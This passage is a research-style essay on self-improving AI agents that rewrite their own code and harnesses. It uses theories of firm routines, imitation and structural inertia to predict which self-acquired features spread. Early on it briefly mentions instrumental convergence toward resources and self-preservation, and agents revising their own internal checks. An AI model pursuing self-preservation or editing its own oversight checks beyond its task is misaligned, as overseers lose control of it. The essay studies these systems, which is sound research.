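# Predicting which self-acquired meta-capabilities spread across self-improving agents

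## Self-improving agents and what it means for a feature to spread

A self-improving agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that changes its own code or instructions and then has to pass a test on a set of tasks. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started one such program with a one-line instruction to modify any part of its codebase, which did not mention memory. Partway through the run, the agent wrote a small tool that saves notes to a file, memory.json, and later versions consulted the file before making their next edits. In one note, the agent wrote that version 55 was the most accurate at predicting which research papers a conference would accept, but rejected too many papers. Version 64 had a better balance, it wrote, and the next step was to combine the two.

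Agents in the same experiment also built plans that change with the number of attempts left and trackers of their own scores, again without being asked. A forecaster would like to know which such features many agents will end up with, and which will last. The answer is also relevant to instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

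Besides its minimal instruction, though, the starting agent received the location of its past test results and the number of rounds remaining, and it could access earlier versions of itself. Because it already had its old results, adding a memory file was a smaller step than the instruction alone would suggest.

### From proofs to tests

The idea is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines but declined to predict the designs, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Asking which features self-improving agents converge on is a more modest version of that question.

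Working programs appeared in the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO stored its rules of thumb as code that it could rewrite and test. It relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules, as Ren, Chen and colleagues recount in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) replaces the human judge with a requirement for proof. A Gödel machine is a theoretical design with two parts, an ordinary problem solver and a searcher that looks for proofs about the machine's own code. It starts with axioms describing its hardware, its rewards and costs, its environment and its initial program. The searcher pairs a candidate rewrite with an attempted proof, and the machine carries out the rewrite only if it has proved that switching now has higher expected utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search for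 something better. Schmidhuber could therefore show that such rewrites are globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the resources available. The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful.

In practice, nobody can prove that a new search tool will help a coding agent, because the effect depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore kept the self-rewriting but replaced the proof with a test. Its agents make a change and then run a programming benchmark. Success on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50% over the run. Other programs did the same, and *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists among them STOP, which improves an optimisation procedure, and Gödel Agent, which modifies its own logic. The literature is now growing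 very fast. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) found 173 preprints on recursive self-improvement by 17 October 2026, and 153 of them dated from that year.

The move from proofs to tests matters for predicting features. Every rewrite in a Gödel machine would come with a proof that it was worth making, but an agent that only has to pass tests may have a feature either because it helped or because it came with another change that did.

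### The self-modification loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from a single coding agent and ran for 80 rounds, with one new agent per round. Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive, the stored collection of past versions. The choice is a lottery, weighted towards agents that score well and have few children so far. The Hyperagents system uses a similar lottery, for which Zhang and colleagues give the weights:

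weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here *a* is the agent's score, *m* is the average score of the three best agents, and *n* is the number of working children the agent already has. In a made-up example where *m* is 0.6, an agent that scores 0.6 and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that scores 0.5 and has no children gets about 0.27 × 1 = 0.27, so the weaker agent is nearly three times as likely to become a parent. Fitness, meaning whatever determines how many descendants a version gets, is therefore not quite the same as the benchmark score, although the score is its main component in most experiments.

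The parent then edits a copy of itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model follows a prompt written by the researchers to read the logs of an attempted task, pick one improvement and describe it as a programming problem. The parent then solves that problem in the copy's code. The resulting child takes a short test of ten tasks, and a longer one if it does well enough. The system stores the child in an archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored poorly, and discards it otherwise. Every stored agent keeps some chance of becoming a parent, so a feature that looks useless now can still be passed on many rounds later.

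In this loop, the task agent is the part of the program that solves tasks, and the meta agent is the part that modifies the program. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one coding agent does both, which works because editing its own code is a coding task. This works less well for a task like reviewing papers, since a better reviewer is not necessarily a better programmer. The Hyperagents system puts a separate task agent and meta agent into one editable program, so the meta agent can rewrite itself too.

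In the main Hyperagents runs, the agents can change the harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model whose weights stay fixed. (Ren and colleagues call this a scaffold.) The agents cannot change the model, the tasks and their scoring, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) allow an agent to revise its own internal checks, which belong to the harness, but not the final scoring of its performance.

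Changing only the harness can greatly improve an agent's performance. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised a Qwen model's score on the programming benchmark Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing its weights.

*SelfSearch* (2026) describes agents that edit themselves using records of earlier self-improvement attempts, without a reward signal. If a feature becomes common among these agents, selection on a benchmark score cannot be the reason.

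### Memory, self-monitoring and budget tracking

A meta-capability is a feature that helps an agent improve itself rather than solve one particular task. For example, a checklist for judging papers makes the task agent better, while a record of which past changes to the checklist worked is a meta-capability because it helps with the next change. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) stresses that it is possible to produce stronger agents without producing stronger ways of improving them.

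The memory file from the start of this section is one example of a meta-capability. It carries information about any subject from one round of editing to the next.

Self-monitoring means that an agent measures its own results and diagnoses its own errors across versions. *Hyperagents* (Zhang et al.) describes an agent that accepted 99% of the papers it reviewed and got 49% of the decisions right, about the same as chance. The meta agent had added code that counts how often each verdict appears and warns when one dominates. After the warning and a correction, accuracy rose to 63%.

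Budget tracking means adapting plans to the computation or number of attempts that remain. One agent advised itself to consider fundamental changes to its reasoning and architecture when more than five rounds remained, to refine what it had and fix bugs when three to five remained, and to make only conservative changes when two or fewer remained. The starting program already supplied the number of rounds left, and the agent invented only a use for it, so this is a weaker case of spontaneous resource tracking than if the agent had also begun counting the rounds itself.

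In real code these categories overlap. One agent's performance tracker saves every score to a file, which is memory, and subtracts the average of the previous five scores from the average of the latest five, which is self-monitoring. Anyone who counts how many agents "have memory" must first decide whether a tracker like this counts.

A count also has to separate what agents acquired from what people gave them. In *Position*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) divide managing one's own learning into knowing one's abilities, planning what to learn, and evaluating how the learning went. They call these functions intrinsic when the agent performs them and extrinsic when a fixed, human-designed procedure does. The Darwin Gödel Machine diagnoses its failures with a prompt its designers wrote, whereas some agents in the Hyperagents system wrote their own code for analysing past results. Only the agent-written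 code is evidence about what agents add on their own.

### Three routes by which a feature spreads

Suppose an archive holds 100 agents and 60 of them have a memory tool. This could have happened in at least three ways.

One is reinvention, where the feature arises independently in different places. Zhang and colleagues saw something like it in a side experiment in *Hyperagents*, where agents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The rule was random at first, but in all five runs the agents soon replaced it with a version of a textbook method that adds a bonus for options tried only a few times.

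Inheritance is simpler because a child is an edited copy of its parent and keeps everything the edit did not remove. An agent version and all its descendants form a lineage, and a feature can spread through a whole lineage after being invented once.

Copying moves a feature from one lineage to another. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, an agent that failed a task can receive the record of how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. Liu and colleagues do not copy source files between lineages, so the agent has to work out what the other agent did differently and build that into its own code. *MetaShare* (2026) uses a more abstract shared record of which kinds of change helped and which hurt, and agents in every lineage get advice from it on what to adopt and what to avoid.

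The figure of 60 out of 100 could come from one early invention and 59 descendants, from 60 separate inventions, or from a few inventions and a lot of copying. These possibilities differ greatly as evidence that memory is useful. Sixty separate inventions would suggest that agents in this setting reliably arrive at memory. One invention with 59 descendants is a single event. Selection acts on whole agents, so memory may have spread without being useful because the same program contained something that was, such as a better editing tool.

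A family tree helps, since it shows which version first had a feature and which agents descend from it. But I do not think it is sufficient, because it usually records one parent per child, and in the Hyperagents system the meta agent can read the whole archive. If a memory tool appears in two distant branches, the later agent may have invented it independently or found it in the earlier agent's files. Comparing the code does not settle this either, because an agent that takes an idea from another lineage and writes its own version, as in the Mendel Gödel Machine, may leave no shared text.

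If separate runs have no common archive, agents in one run can't have inherited or copied a feature from another. The agents may still look alike because of shared origin, meaning that they use the same model, training data or starting code. The parent-selection rule above is a good example, since a language model's training data could well have included that textbook method.

### Acquiring a feature and keeping it

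An agent acquires a feature when an edit adds it. For the feature to last, the new version has to run, enter the archive and become a parent, and its descendants have to keep the feature through their own edits. A feature that agents invent often and delete just as often would be common in a list of inventions but rare among the latest versions.

Counting the archived agents that have a feature doesn't show whether the feature is being kept. The archive stores old versions indefinitely, so the count can never fall, even if every recent agent has dropped the feature. Wei and colleagues make a related distinction between a program that is in the archive, available for further search, and one that has been adopted, meaning that later tasks run on it. To measure keeping, one could take the parents that have a feature and calculate the share of their children that still have it. Even in those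 children, the code may be present without anything calling it.

An agent can also keep the code for a feature, such as a memory tool, while losing much of the benefit it once provided. Wei and colleagues show that if each later update is allowed to make an agent slightly worse at its old tasks, the total loss can be as large as the sum of the allowed losses. Twenty updates that each lower performance by at most one percentage point could together lower it by twenty.

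Theories of firms are relevant because firms, like self-improving agents, vary, face selection, and carry much of their know-how in working practices that others can copy. Economists and sociologists, including Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, have studied for decades which of these practices spread and which ones firms keep.

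## Firm routines: how working practices are selected and copied

In the 1950s the economist Milton Friedman used an argument from natural selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. He argued that competition would remove firms that did not, so it hardly mattered how managers made decisions. If he was right, we could predict which working practices survive by finding the most profitable ones. Sidney Winter examined the argument in his doctoral thesis, using simple models of an industry, and recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

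Winter and another economist, Richard Nelson, then developed a theory of selection without that guarantee. *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) describes a firm in terms of its routines, which are repeatable patterns of activity that store its know-how. A routine can be a way of machining a part or a rule for deciding how much to spend on research. Firms mostly keep the routines they have. Firms whose routines happen to be profitable grow, and other firms try to copy those routines, so a practice can take over an industry without anyone having worked out that it was the best available.

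The equivalent claim for self-improving agents is that memory or self-monitoring becomes common because agents with it leave more descendants or because other agents copy it.

### Why firms repeat themselves

Nelson and Winter argue that organisations mostly "remember by doing", though manuals and files hold some of their knowledge. For example, a crane operator has learned that a certain hand signal means "down a little more", and the signal is useless unless the person on the ground has learned it too. Each worker has to know one job and recognise the cues for it, but nobody has to write this down or understand the whole site. The daily work keeps each worker's knowledge fresh.

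A firm in steady operation also tends to lose the know-how it does not use. Skills get rusty when people exercise them only briefly every year or two. Managers could schedule drills to keep them up, but drills cost money and produce no output.

There is also a political reason for repetition. The people in a firm want different things, and an established routine amounts to a truce between them over who does how much work and who gets what. A perfectly sensible change can look like an attack on somebody's position, so people leave it alone. (Two sociologists, Michael Hannan and John Freeman, built their own theory around the slowness of firms to change.)

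Firms usually change their routines in response to problems. When the income from a routine stops covering its costs, the firm has to respond, typically by looking for a new routine. Smaller problems can also prompt a change. Nelson and Winter imagine a repairman who fixes a machine and mentions that this fault has become common since the supplier began making the part from aluminium. His remark could lead the firm to buy a different kind of machine. The search for improvements also follows habits. Engineers look for something to mechanise, and operations researchers build a model. We can therefore predict fairly well how a firm will search, but not what it will find.

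Most new practices that firms find are combinations of routines they already had. The best components are reliable routines that people can put into a new arrangement without re-examining how they work. If the same holds for agents, self-contained features should get reused more than features that run throughout an agent's prompts. A tool that saves notes to a file is a good candidate for reuse because a later version of the agent can call it without rewriting it.

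Reliable habits can also do harm. In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, Cohen and Bacdayan (1994) studied routines in the laboratory by having pairs of people play a card game. They describe routines as a major source of speed and reliability that can seriously hurt performance when people automatically apply them in unsuitable situations.

### The simulation, step by step

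Nelson, Winter and Schuette (1976), in *Technical Change in an Evolutionary Model*, published an early computer simulation of the theory, and the 1982 book made this kind of model famous. Windrum (2004), in *Neo-Schumpeterian Simulation Models*, describes the rules of the book's growth model. Every firm makes the same product. Firms differ in their production technique, which fixes how much labour and capital each unit of output takes. A round of the simulation goes roughly like this:

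1. Each firm produces with its one technique and earns whatever return that technique allows.
2. A firm whose rate of return is above a set threshold does not search for anything better.
3. A firm below the threshold searches. It may look for an undiscovered technique, and its chance of finding a particular one falls steadily with the distance from the technique it uses now. Or it may imitate another firm, in which case its chance of picking a technique is proportional to that technique's share of total output.
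4. The firm switches if the new technique looks more profitable than its own.
5. Efficient firms gain market share, inefficient firms shrink and eventually disappear, and new firms enter.

Because of the threshold, a firm can keep a mediocre technique indefinitely as long as its returns stay acceptable, so survival in this model doesn't prove that a technique is good. The imitation rule also favours techniques that are already popular. A technique that accounts for 40% of output is four times as likely to turn up in an imitator's search as one that accounts for 10%, regardless of their merits. Firms can still reject a popular technique that is worse than their own, but a good technique with few users may go unnoticed for a long time.

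Windrum points out that the growth and decline of firms in the last step works much like the replicator equation, a formula from biology:

rate of change of a technique's share = its share × (its fitness − average fitness)

This process can be slow. Suppose firms with a better technique start with 10% of an industry's output and grow by 8% a year, while the others grow by 3%. The firms with the better technique would take about 46 years to reach half of the industry's output. Imitation can shorten this a great deal, because the technique can then spread to other firms without its first users having to grow.

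If each technique's fitness stays constant, the fittest one present eventually displaces the rest. This may not happen when the payoff from a technique depends on how many others use it, as with a technical standard. Windrum cites several models in which an inferior technology takes an early lead and prevails over better ones.

The simulation reproduced the broad paths of output, capital, labour and wages in the American economy over the first half of the twentieth century. It also linked large differences in firm size to firms' success at innovating. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Windrum notes, conventional growth models could match the same totals, and modellers of that generation rarely checked whether their results held under different parameters. The simulation is better understood as showing that realistic growth does not require firms to maximise anything.

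Some later variants bear more directly on self-improving agents. Windrum describes one by Murat Yildizoglu in which some firms spend a fixed share of their profit on research, while others adjust their spending based on their own and their rivals' performance. The adjusting firms tended to take over, which is a simulated example of something like a meta-capability spreading by selection.

In a variant by Witold Kwasnicki and Halina Kwasnicka, no knowledge barrier keeps firms from opening a plant for a new product, and the whole industry quickly converges on each new success. How fast a practice spreads depends heavily on how hard it is to copy.

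### Copying from a working example

Nelson and Winter assume in their models, as economics textbooks do, that a firm can double its output by building an identical second plant, but they don't really believe it. They cite the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who watched a new machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary fail for a year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked in Germany. Polanyi attributed the failure to missing know-how that nobody could put into words.

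A firm that copies its own plant can use the old one as what Nelson and Winter call a template. When something goes wrong in the new plant, people can check how it is done in the old one. New staff can watch the person who already does the job, or that person can move to the new plant after a successor has been trained. A few experienced people may be enough to get the new plant going, and the firm can often spare them from the old one.

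A rival has no template. It can take the product apart or hire away some employees, but it has to fill the remaining gaps itself. Taking the product apart may be enough if the product is a new combination of standard parts. Otherwise the rival is likely to end up with a substantially different routine, which may work just as well or not at all.

Winter and Gabriel Szulanski developed the idea of the template in *Replication as Strategy* (2001), which is about companies such as McDonald's that grow by opening many similar outlets. Such a company seldom knows exactly which features make an outlet successful, a problem that management researchers call causal ambiguity. This makes it risky to leave out parts that look unimportant. Winter and Szulanski advise copying the working example as closely as possible and adapting the copy only once it performs as well as the original.

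Practices often fail to spread even inside one company, where nobody is trying to keep them secret. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, surveyed participants in 122 transfers of practices within eight companies. The most important barriers were causal ambiguity, a difficult relationship between the two units, and the recipients' lack of the background knowledge to use the practice. These mattered more than poor motivation, such as resentment of ideas from another department, which is a common explanation for failed transfers. However, the data are participants' own ratings, and people may find it easier to report that a practice was hard to understand than that they did not want it.

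Franchises make a good test because their outlets share a brand and a business format but differ in how closely they follow it. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, 2012) found that outlets of a large American non-food franchise were more likely to fail if they departed from the standard format. *Presumptive Adaptation and the Effectiveness of Knowledge Transfer* (Szulanski and Robert Jensen, 2006) followed a franchise as it expanded abroad. Growth stalled when the local operator adapted the format from the start, and became rapid when the operator copied it closely.

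Both results fit the advice to copy first and adapt later, but neither comes from an experiment. An outlet may start selling unusual products because it is already failing, and a young foreign network changes in many ways besides how closely it copies.

### Routines that change other routines

Some of a firm's routines exist to change its other routines. For example, a company might hold a review after every project and then rewrite its procedures. In *Deliberate Learning and the Evolution of Dynamic Capabilities*, Zollo and Winter (2002) use the term dynamic capability for a stable, learned pattern of activity through which an organisation modifies its operating routines. This is the closest concept to a meta-capability in research on firms.

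Zollo and Winter distinguish accumulating experience from deliberately discussing it and writing it down. Writing takes more effort, and they argue that it is most worthwhile when a task is rare, varies from one occasion to the next, and leaves people unsure why some attempts worked. An agent's edits to its own code vary a lot and often have unclear effects, so by this reasoning a written record should be fairly valuable to the agent.

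Winter (2003) points out in *Understanding Dynamic Capabilities* that a standing capacity for change costs money even when nothing needs changing. A firm can instead improvise when a problem comes up, which costs little the rest of the time and may work better if the firm seldom needs to change. An agent has a similar choice between maintaining a memory system and searching its old logs when it gets stuck.

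Suppose an ordinary edit raises an agent's benchmark score by 1 point, and the agent is deciding whether to use one edit to build a memory system instead. The memory system doesn't raise the score at first, but it increases the gain from each later edit to 1.3 points because the agent repeats fewer mistakes. Reading and tidying the notes uses computation that would have added 0.1 points per edit, so the net gain from each later edit is 1.2 points.

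| Edits left, including the one used for building | Total gain without memory | Total gain with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 22.8 |
| 80 | 80.0 | 94.8 |

A memory is worth building if its benefit per edit minus its upkeep per edit, multiplied by the number of later edits, exceeds the points lost in building it. With these numbers, the agent needs more than five later edits. If the notes grew so long that upkeep rose above 0.3 points per edit, the memory would not be worth building, however many edits remained.

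Only edits along the same lineage count. A run of 80 rounds with one new agent per round could produce a single chain of 80 edits, or many branches that are each too short to justify building their own memory system. If an early ancestor builds one system for all the branches, many more edits can benefit from that work.

A new version must also become a parent before its memory can help later versions. In the example, the version that built the memory scores 1 point lower than a sibling that made an ordinary edit. This difference matters little under the parent lottery in the Hyperagents system. If the best agents average 60%, the sibling scores 51%, the version with memory scores 50%, and neither has children yet, the version with memory is only about 7% less likely than its sibling to become a parent. A rule that always picked the higher scorer would choose the sibling. Whether a feature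 with delayed benefits survives may therefore depend as much on how researchers choose parents as on how useful the feature is.

### The dispute over routines as genes

Nelson and Winter compare routines to genes because routines preserve a firm's characteristics over time. Economists had long argued about such comparisons. In *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm*, Edith Penrose (1952) objected to explaining the survival of firms by natural selection. She argued that people in firms have purposes and can deliberately change both the firm and its surroundings. Economists who treat an innovation like a chance mutation ignore the best explanation of it, which is what the innovator was trying to do.

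Nelson and Winter's theory already allows for much of this, because it draws on Lamarckian as well as Darwinian ideas of evolution. In the theory, firms pass on what they have learned, and new variants tend to appear when people run into trouble and look for a solution. An innovation is therefore usually an attempt to solve a problem, though it may not work.

The argument resumed when Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen defended generalised Darwinism, the view that variation, selection and inheritance help explain change in any population, biological or not, whose members differ and pass on some of their characteristics. Critics such as Ulrich Witt and Christian Cordes replied that economic variation is not independent of selection, because people anticipate what will sell and drop many bad ideas before trying them. They also doubted that principles abstract enough to cover both organisms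 and firms could explain much about either.

Hodgson and Knudsen argue in *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010) that Darwinian principles don't require variation to be random. People's foresight is limited, so competition still selects among the results of their deliberate plans. The purposes behind those plans also need an explanation. Hodgson and Knudsen also distinguish the routine, which gets passed on, from the firm, which competes as a whole.

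This seems a good answer to Penrose, but it does not make the theory much more useful for forecasting. People who agree that selection operates on firms can still disagree about which routines will spread. Predicting that requires the details Nelson and Winter focused on, such as what prompts a search and how hard a routine is to copy, and several of those details are different for agents.

### Where agents differ from firms

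Agents differ from firms most obviously in how they copy practices. A child agent begins as an exact copy of its parent's code, whereas a factory can lose part of a routine when a skilled worker retires. Inheritance among agents is therefore close to the perfect replication that Nelson and Winter assumed in their models but doubted in real factories.

Moving a single feature is riskier than copying the whole agent, because code depends on the prompts and tools around it and on the language model that runs it. A memory tool copied perfectly into an agent that never opens the memory file would improve nothing, as with the light-bulb machine in Hungary. A copy of the whole agent preserves whatever made the feature work, even if nobody knows what that was, whereas extracting the feature means guessing which surroundings it needs. Replacing the language model beneath unchanged code carries a similar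 risk.

Variation is also more directed in agents than Nelson and Winter assumed for firms. A language model usually makes an edit to fix a particular failure, so Penrose's objection has some force here. Nelson and Winter argue that a worker trying to do a better job can beat random change, but that a change that looks like an obvious improvement to one worker often causes harm elsewhere in the firm, because nobody understands the whole system. A meta agent might be able to read an entire small program, which would help, but it still cannot reliably predict the test results.

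Directed variation also complicates the evidence. If language models tend to suggest memory whenever someone asks them to improve an agent, memory will be common before any selection has occurred.

The truce among employees has no real equivalent among AI agents. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, argues that agents do not defend their status or form coalitions, and that people can copy and reset them with few social consequences. This removes one reason firms repeat their routines, although parts of a program can still depend on each other in ways that make change risky. Liu studies groups of cooperating agents. In simulations and real runs, groups modelled on human organisations often performed worse when the arrangement added handoffs that lost information, which is a reason to be cautious about applying lessons from firms to agents.

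Perhaps the most important difference is that a firm tends to lose a routine it stops using, so a practice found in 100 firms is one that people there actually carry out. An agent's unused code does not degrade and takes almost no resources to store, so finding the same memory tool in 100 agents is weaker evidence that the tool is doing anything.

Success also protects a routine less in agents than in firms. In the simulation, a firm with good returns stops searching. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems, even the best performers keep producing modified children, so their features continue to be edited. But editing does not remove a feature for good, because old versions can still become parents. *Impact of meta-roles on the evolution of organisational institutions* (Afshar Sedigh, Purvis and colleagues, 2020) mentions Hodgson's complaint that Nelson and Winter's method neglects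 birth and death. An archive of agents includes birth, because it adds new versions, but it never removes old ones.

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) notes that routines, unlike genes, operate within systems of governance that people deliberately design. Researchers likewise set most of the rules in agent experiments, so a feature that succeeds under one set of rules may fail under another.

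### What to expect of memory, self-monitoring and budget tracking

Research on firms makes no direct predictions about these agents, so the following are inferences.

Memory should do best in long lineages, where many later edits can benefit from it. Once an agent has a memory tool, its descendants will probably keep the code, because the tool is self-contained and takes little storage. But they may stop using it, since reading the notes takes more computation as they accumulate, and a later version might skip them without deleting anything. A researcher could check this by counting how often recent agents open the notes file.

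Self-monitoring can help sooner. The warning about lopsided verdicts in *Hyperagents*, for example, helped as soon as it led to a correction, without needing dozens of later edits. If trouble prompts search in agents as it does in firms, monitoring code should appear mostly after poor results. Yildizoglu's simulation suggests that lineages that adjust their search to their results should outgrow those that don't. But Nelson and Winter warn that heavy controls can block changes a firm needs, and an agent that keeps checking itself against an outdated measure could have the same problem.

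The case for budget tracking is weaker. Budget tracking is useful only when a run has a limit and the agent knows roughly what it is. Much of the benefit comes from avoiding late mistakes, such as building a memory system with three edits left, when few descendants remain for selection to act on. Advice to try bold changes early could help sooner. Still, if budget tracking turns out to be very common, the more likely explanations are that agents inherited it along with something more useful or that language models tend to write such plans anyway.

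The clearest test of the selection-and-copying view is to compare separate runs. If agents get their practices mainly through inheritance and copying, agents within one run should resemble each other more than they resemble agents from other runs. If memory appeared just as reliably in runs that shared no archive, selection might explain why it lasted in each run, but something else would have to explain why it kept appearing.

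## Structural inertia: why firms keep what they have

Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) that a practice can last because removing it is dangerous. Structural inertia is the tendency of organisations to change their core features more slowly than their surroundings change. A firm that reorganises every ten years has high inertia if its industry's technology changes every two years, but low inertia if it changes every fifty.

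Hannan and Freeman argued that competition produces firms that are slow to change, rather than weeding them out. If something similar happens to self-improving agents, nearly every late version of an agent could have a feature that stopped helping many rounds ago.

### Why selection might favour slow organisations

Hannan and Freeman start by assuming that organisations fail more often when they lack reliability and accountability. Reliability means little variation in the quality and timing of what an organisation delivers. Customers and investors often care about this and may pay extra for it. An airline passenger, for example, gains little from a crew that is brilliant on average but sometimes forgets a step. People also want accountability, meaning that the organisation can document how it used its resources and reconstruct how it reached a decision.

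They then argue that reliability and accountability require a structure that reproduces itself from day to day. A hospital ward needs the same roles, chain of command and procedures on Tuesday as on Monday, even if half the nurses are different. Organisations achieve this by using standard routines and getting people to take the arrangements for granted.

But they argue that whatever makes a structure reproducible also makes it hard to change. Staff who take a procedure for granted do not look for alternatives, and a rule that survives the departure of half the nurses can probably survive a reforming manager too. Selection therefore favours organisations with high inertia, as a by-product of favouring dependable ones.

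Hannan and Freeman add that structures become more reproducible with age, as people learn their roles, so older organisations should be harder to change and less likely to fail. They also expect inertia to increase with size.

The step from "reproducible" to "hard to change" seems the weakest. A restaurant chain can run thousands of nearly identical outlets and still change all their menus with one instruction. Software is a more extreme case, since a computer can copy a program perfectly and a programmer can edit it in seconds. If agents have inertia, it has to come from what breaks when somebody edits them.

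### Core and peripheral features

Hannan and Freeman accept that organisations change all the time. Their inertia claim mainly concerns four core features: an organisation's stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy (the kinds of customers it serves and how it attracts resources). Features such as the number of departments, the layers of management and the patterns of communication are peripheral. Organisations change these more often and with less danger.

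Changing a core feature of a firm forces many other changes. A newspaper can add a sports page by hiring a few more reporters, but a political party's newspaper that wants to become a mass-market daily needs different readers, advertisers and journalists, and has to find them while still publishing every morning. Each change can force another, so managers find it hard to predict how long the process will take. The more intricately the parts of the firm depend on one another, the longer it tends to take.

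In the meantime the organisation is less reliable. Staff are learning new roles, and old customers may leave before new ones arrive. New organisations fail unusually often for much the same reasons, a pattern the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe called the liability of newness. Hannan and Freeman argue that a core change brings some of this liability back, even if the new structure is better.

### A reorganisation that pays off after thirteen years

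Suppose that an established firm has a 5% chance of failing each year if it changes nothing. A reorganisation would eventually lower this to 3%, but the risk would be 15% in the first year, and the extra risk would then halve every year:

failure rate in year *t* = 3% + 12% × 0.5^(*t* − 1)

If 1,000 such firms reorganise and another 1,000 do not, these are the numbers that survive:

| End of year | Failure rate that year after reorganising | Reorganised firms left | Unchanged firms left |
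|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 850 | 950 |
| 2 | 9.0% | 774 | 903 |
| 4 | 4.5% | 694 | 815 |
| 8 | 3.1% | 606 | 663 |
| 12 | 3.0% | 536 | 540 |
| 13 | 3.0% | 520 | 513 |

From the fourth year on, a reorganised firm is less likely to fail than an unchanged one. But so many reorganised firms have failed by then that the unchanged group stays larger until year 13. If the industry changes again before that and firms need another reorganisation, the unchanged firms will have done better. An observer who compared the two groups after three years might also wrongly conclude that the new structure was worse, when the transition caused the extra failures.

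*The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004) formalises this reasoning. Its main theorem is that median inertia rises over time in a closed population (one that no new organisations enter). This can happen without any organisation becoming more rigid, because those that attempt change fail more often and the rigid ones make up a growing share of the survivors. Selection favours inertia more strongly when structures are intricate and when people cannot see how the parts connect. A related working paper, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited III*, adds that the effect is stronger when people are less able to foresee the consequences of changes.

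The conclusions of these theorems depend on assumptions that only data can test. The main theorem also does not apply directly to an archive of agents, because an archive is not a closed population.

### The competency trap

A firm can also get stuck with an inferior practice even when trying a better one carries no risk of failure. Barbara Levitt and James March call this a competency trap in *Organizational Learning* (1988). The firm gets good results from the inferior practice, so it uses that practice more, becomes more skilled at it, and never gets enough experience with the better one to make it worth using.

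Suppose a firm scores 68 with its old procedure, which it has mostly mastered. With a new procedure, it would score 50 on the first attempt and 5 points more on each later attempt, up to a maximum of 90. The new procedure scores lower than the old one on the first four attempts and higher from the fifth, but the firm doesn't make up for its early losses until the ninth. A manager who compares the procedures after two trials of the new one will reject it, because the comparison is accurate for those trials but leaves out the later gains.

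Levitt and March expect a firm to abandon its old practice if the alternative has much greater potential, so the competency trap should mostly keep in place practices that are only somewhat worse than the alternative.

If the trap is the problem, longer trials will help. But if the danger lies in disrupting everything connected to a core feature, as in Hannan and Freeman's theory, longer trials could make things worse because the firm would spend more time in the risky period.

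### Studies of change and failure

A study of Finnish newspapers gives some support to the pattern in the worked example. In *Resetting the Clock* (1993), Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett followed 1,011 newspapers between 1771 and 1963. Newspapers that made a major change were more likely to fail soon afterwards, though the added risk faded with time. But a newspaper that had made one kind of change was also more likely to make the same kind again, so organisations can get into the habit of changing as well as of staying the same.

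A study of voluntary social service organisations in Toronto also gave fairly good support to the distinction between core and periphery. In *Organizational Change and Organizational Mortality* (1986), Jitendra Singh, Robert House and David Tucker reported that the effects of core changes were best described as disruptive, whereas peripheral changes tended to help organisations survive.

In *Labor Pains* (2001), James Baron, Hannan and Diane Burton studied young technology companies to find the source of the damage. When leaders changed the company's basic model of employment, more employees left, and the departures hurt later performance. This is evidence that the disruption is real, but it makes the theory harder to apply to agents, because a program has no employees to lose.

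Other results go against the theory. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (1992), Heather Haveman found that after large changes in technology and regulation, California savings and loan associations could improve both their financial performance and their survival by moving into new markets, especially markets close to what they already knew how to do. Evidence also goes against the claim about age. In *A Time to Grow and a Time to Die* (1994), David Barron, Elizabeth West and Hannan found that older credit unions in New York City were more likely to fail, after accounting for size.

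In a 1995 review, *Modeling Internal Organizational Change*, Barnett and Glenn Carroll found the evidence mixed. They suggested this was partly because studies had not separated the effect of going through a change from the effect of the resulting structure. In the worked example, going through the change is harmful and the new structure is beneficial, so a study that measured only the combined effect could find net harm, net benefit or neither, depending on when it ended.

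A more basic problem is that firms choose when to change. A firm that is losing money is more likely both to reorganise and to fail, so failures would follow reorganisations even if reorganising were harmless. Solving this requires someone other than the firms to decide which of them change.

### An experiment in Indian textile mills

In 2008 a team of economists including Nicholas Bloom and Benn Eifert did this with 17 textile firms near Mumbai, which owned 28 plants. They published the results in 2013 as *Does Management Matter?* The firms were large, with about 270 employees on average, and the families that owned them also ran them. According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, factory floors were often dirty and disorganised. On average, 19% of factory workers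 checked for and mended defects in the cloth.

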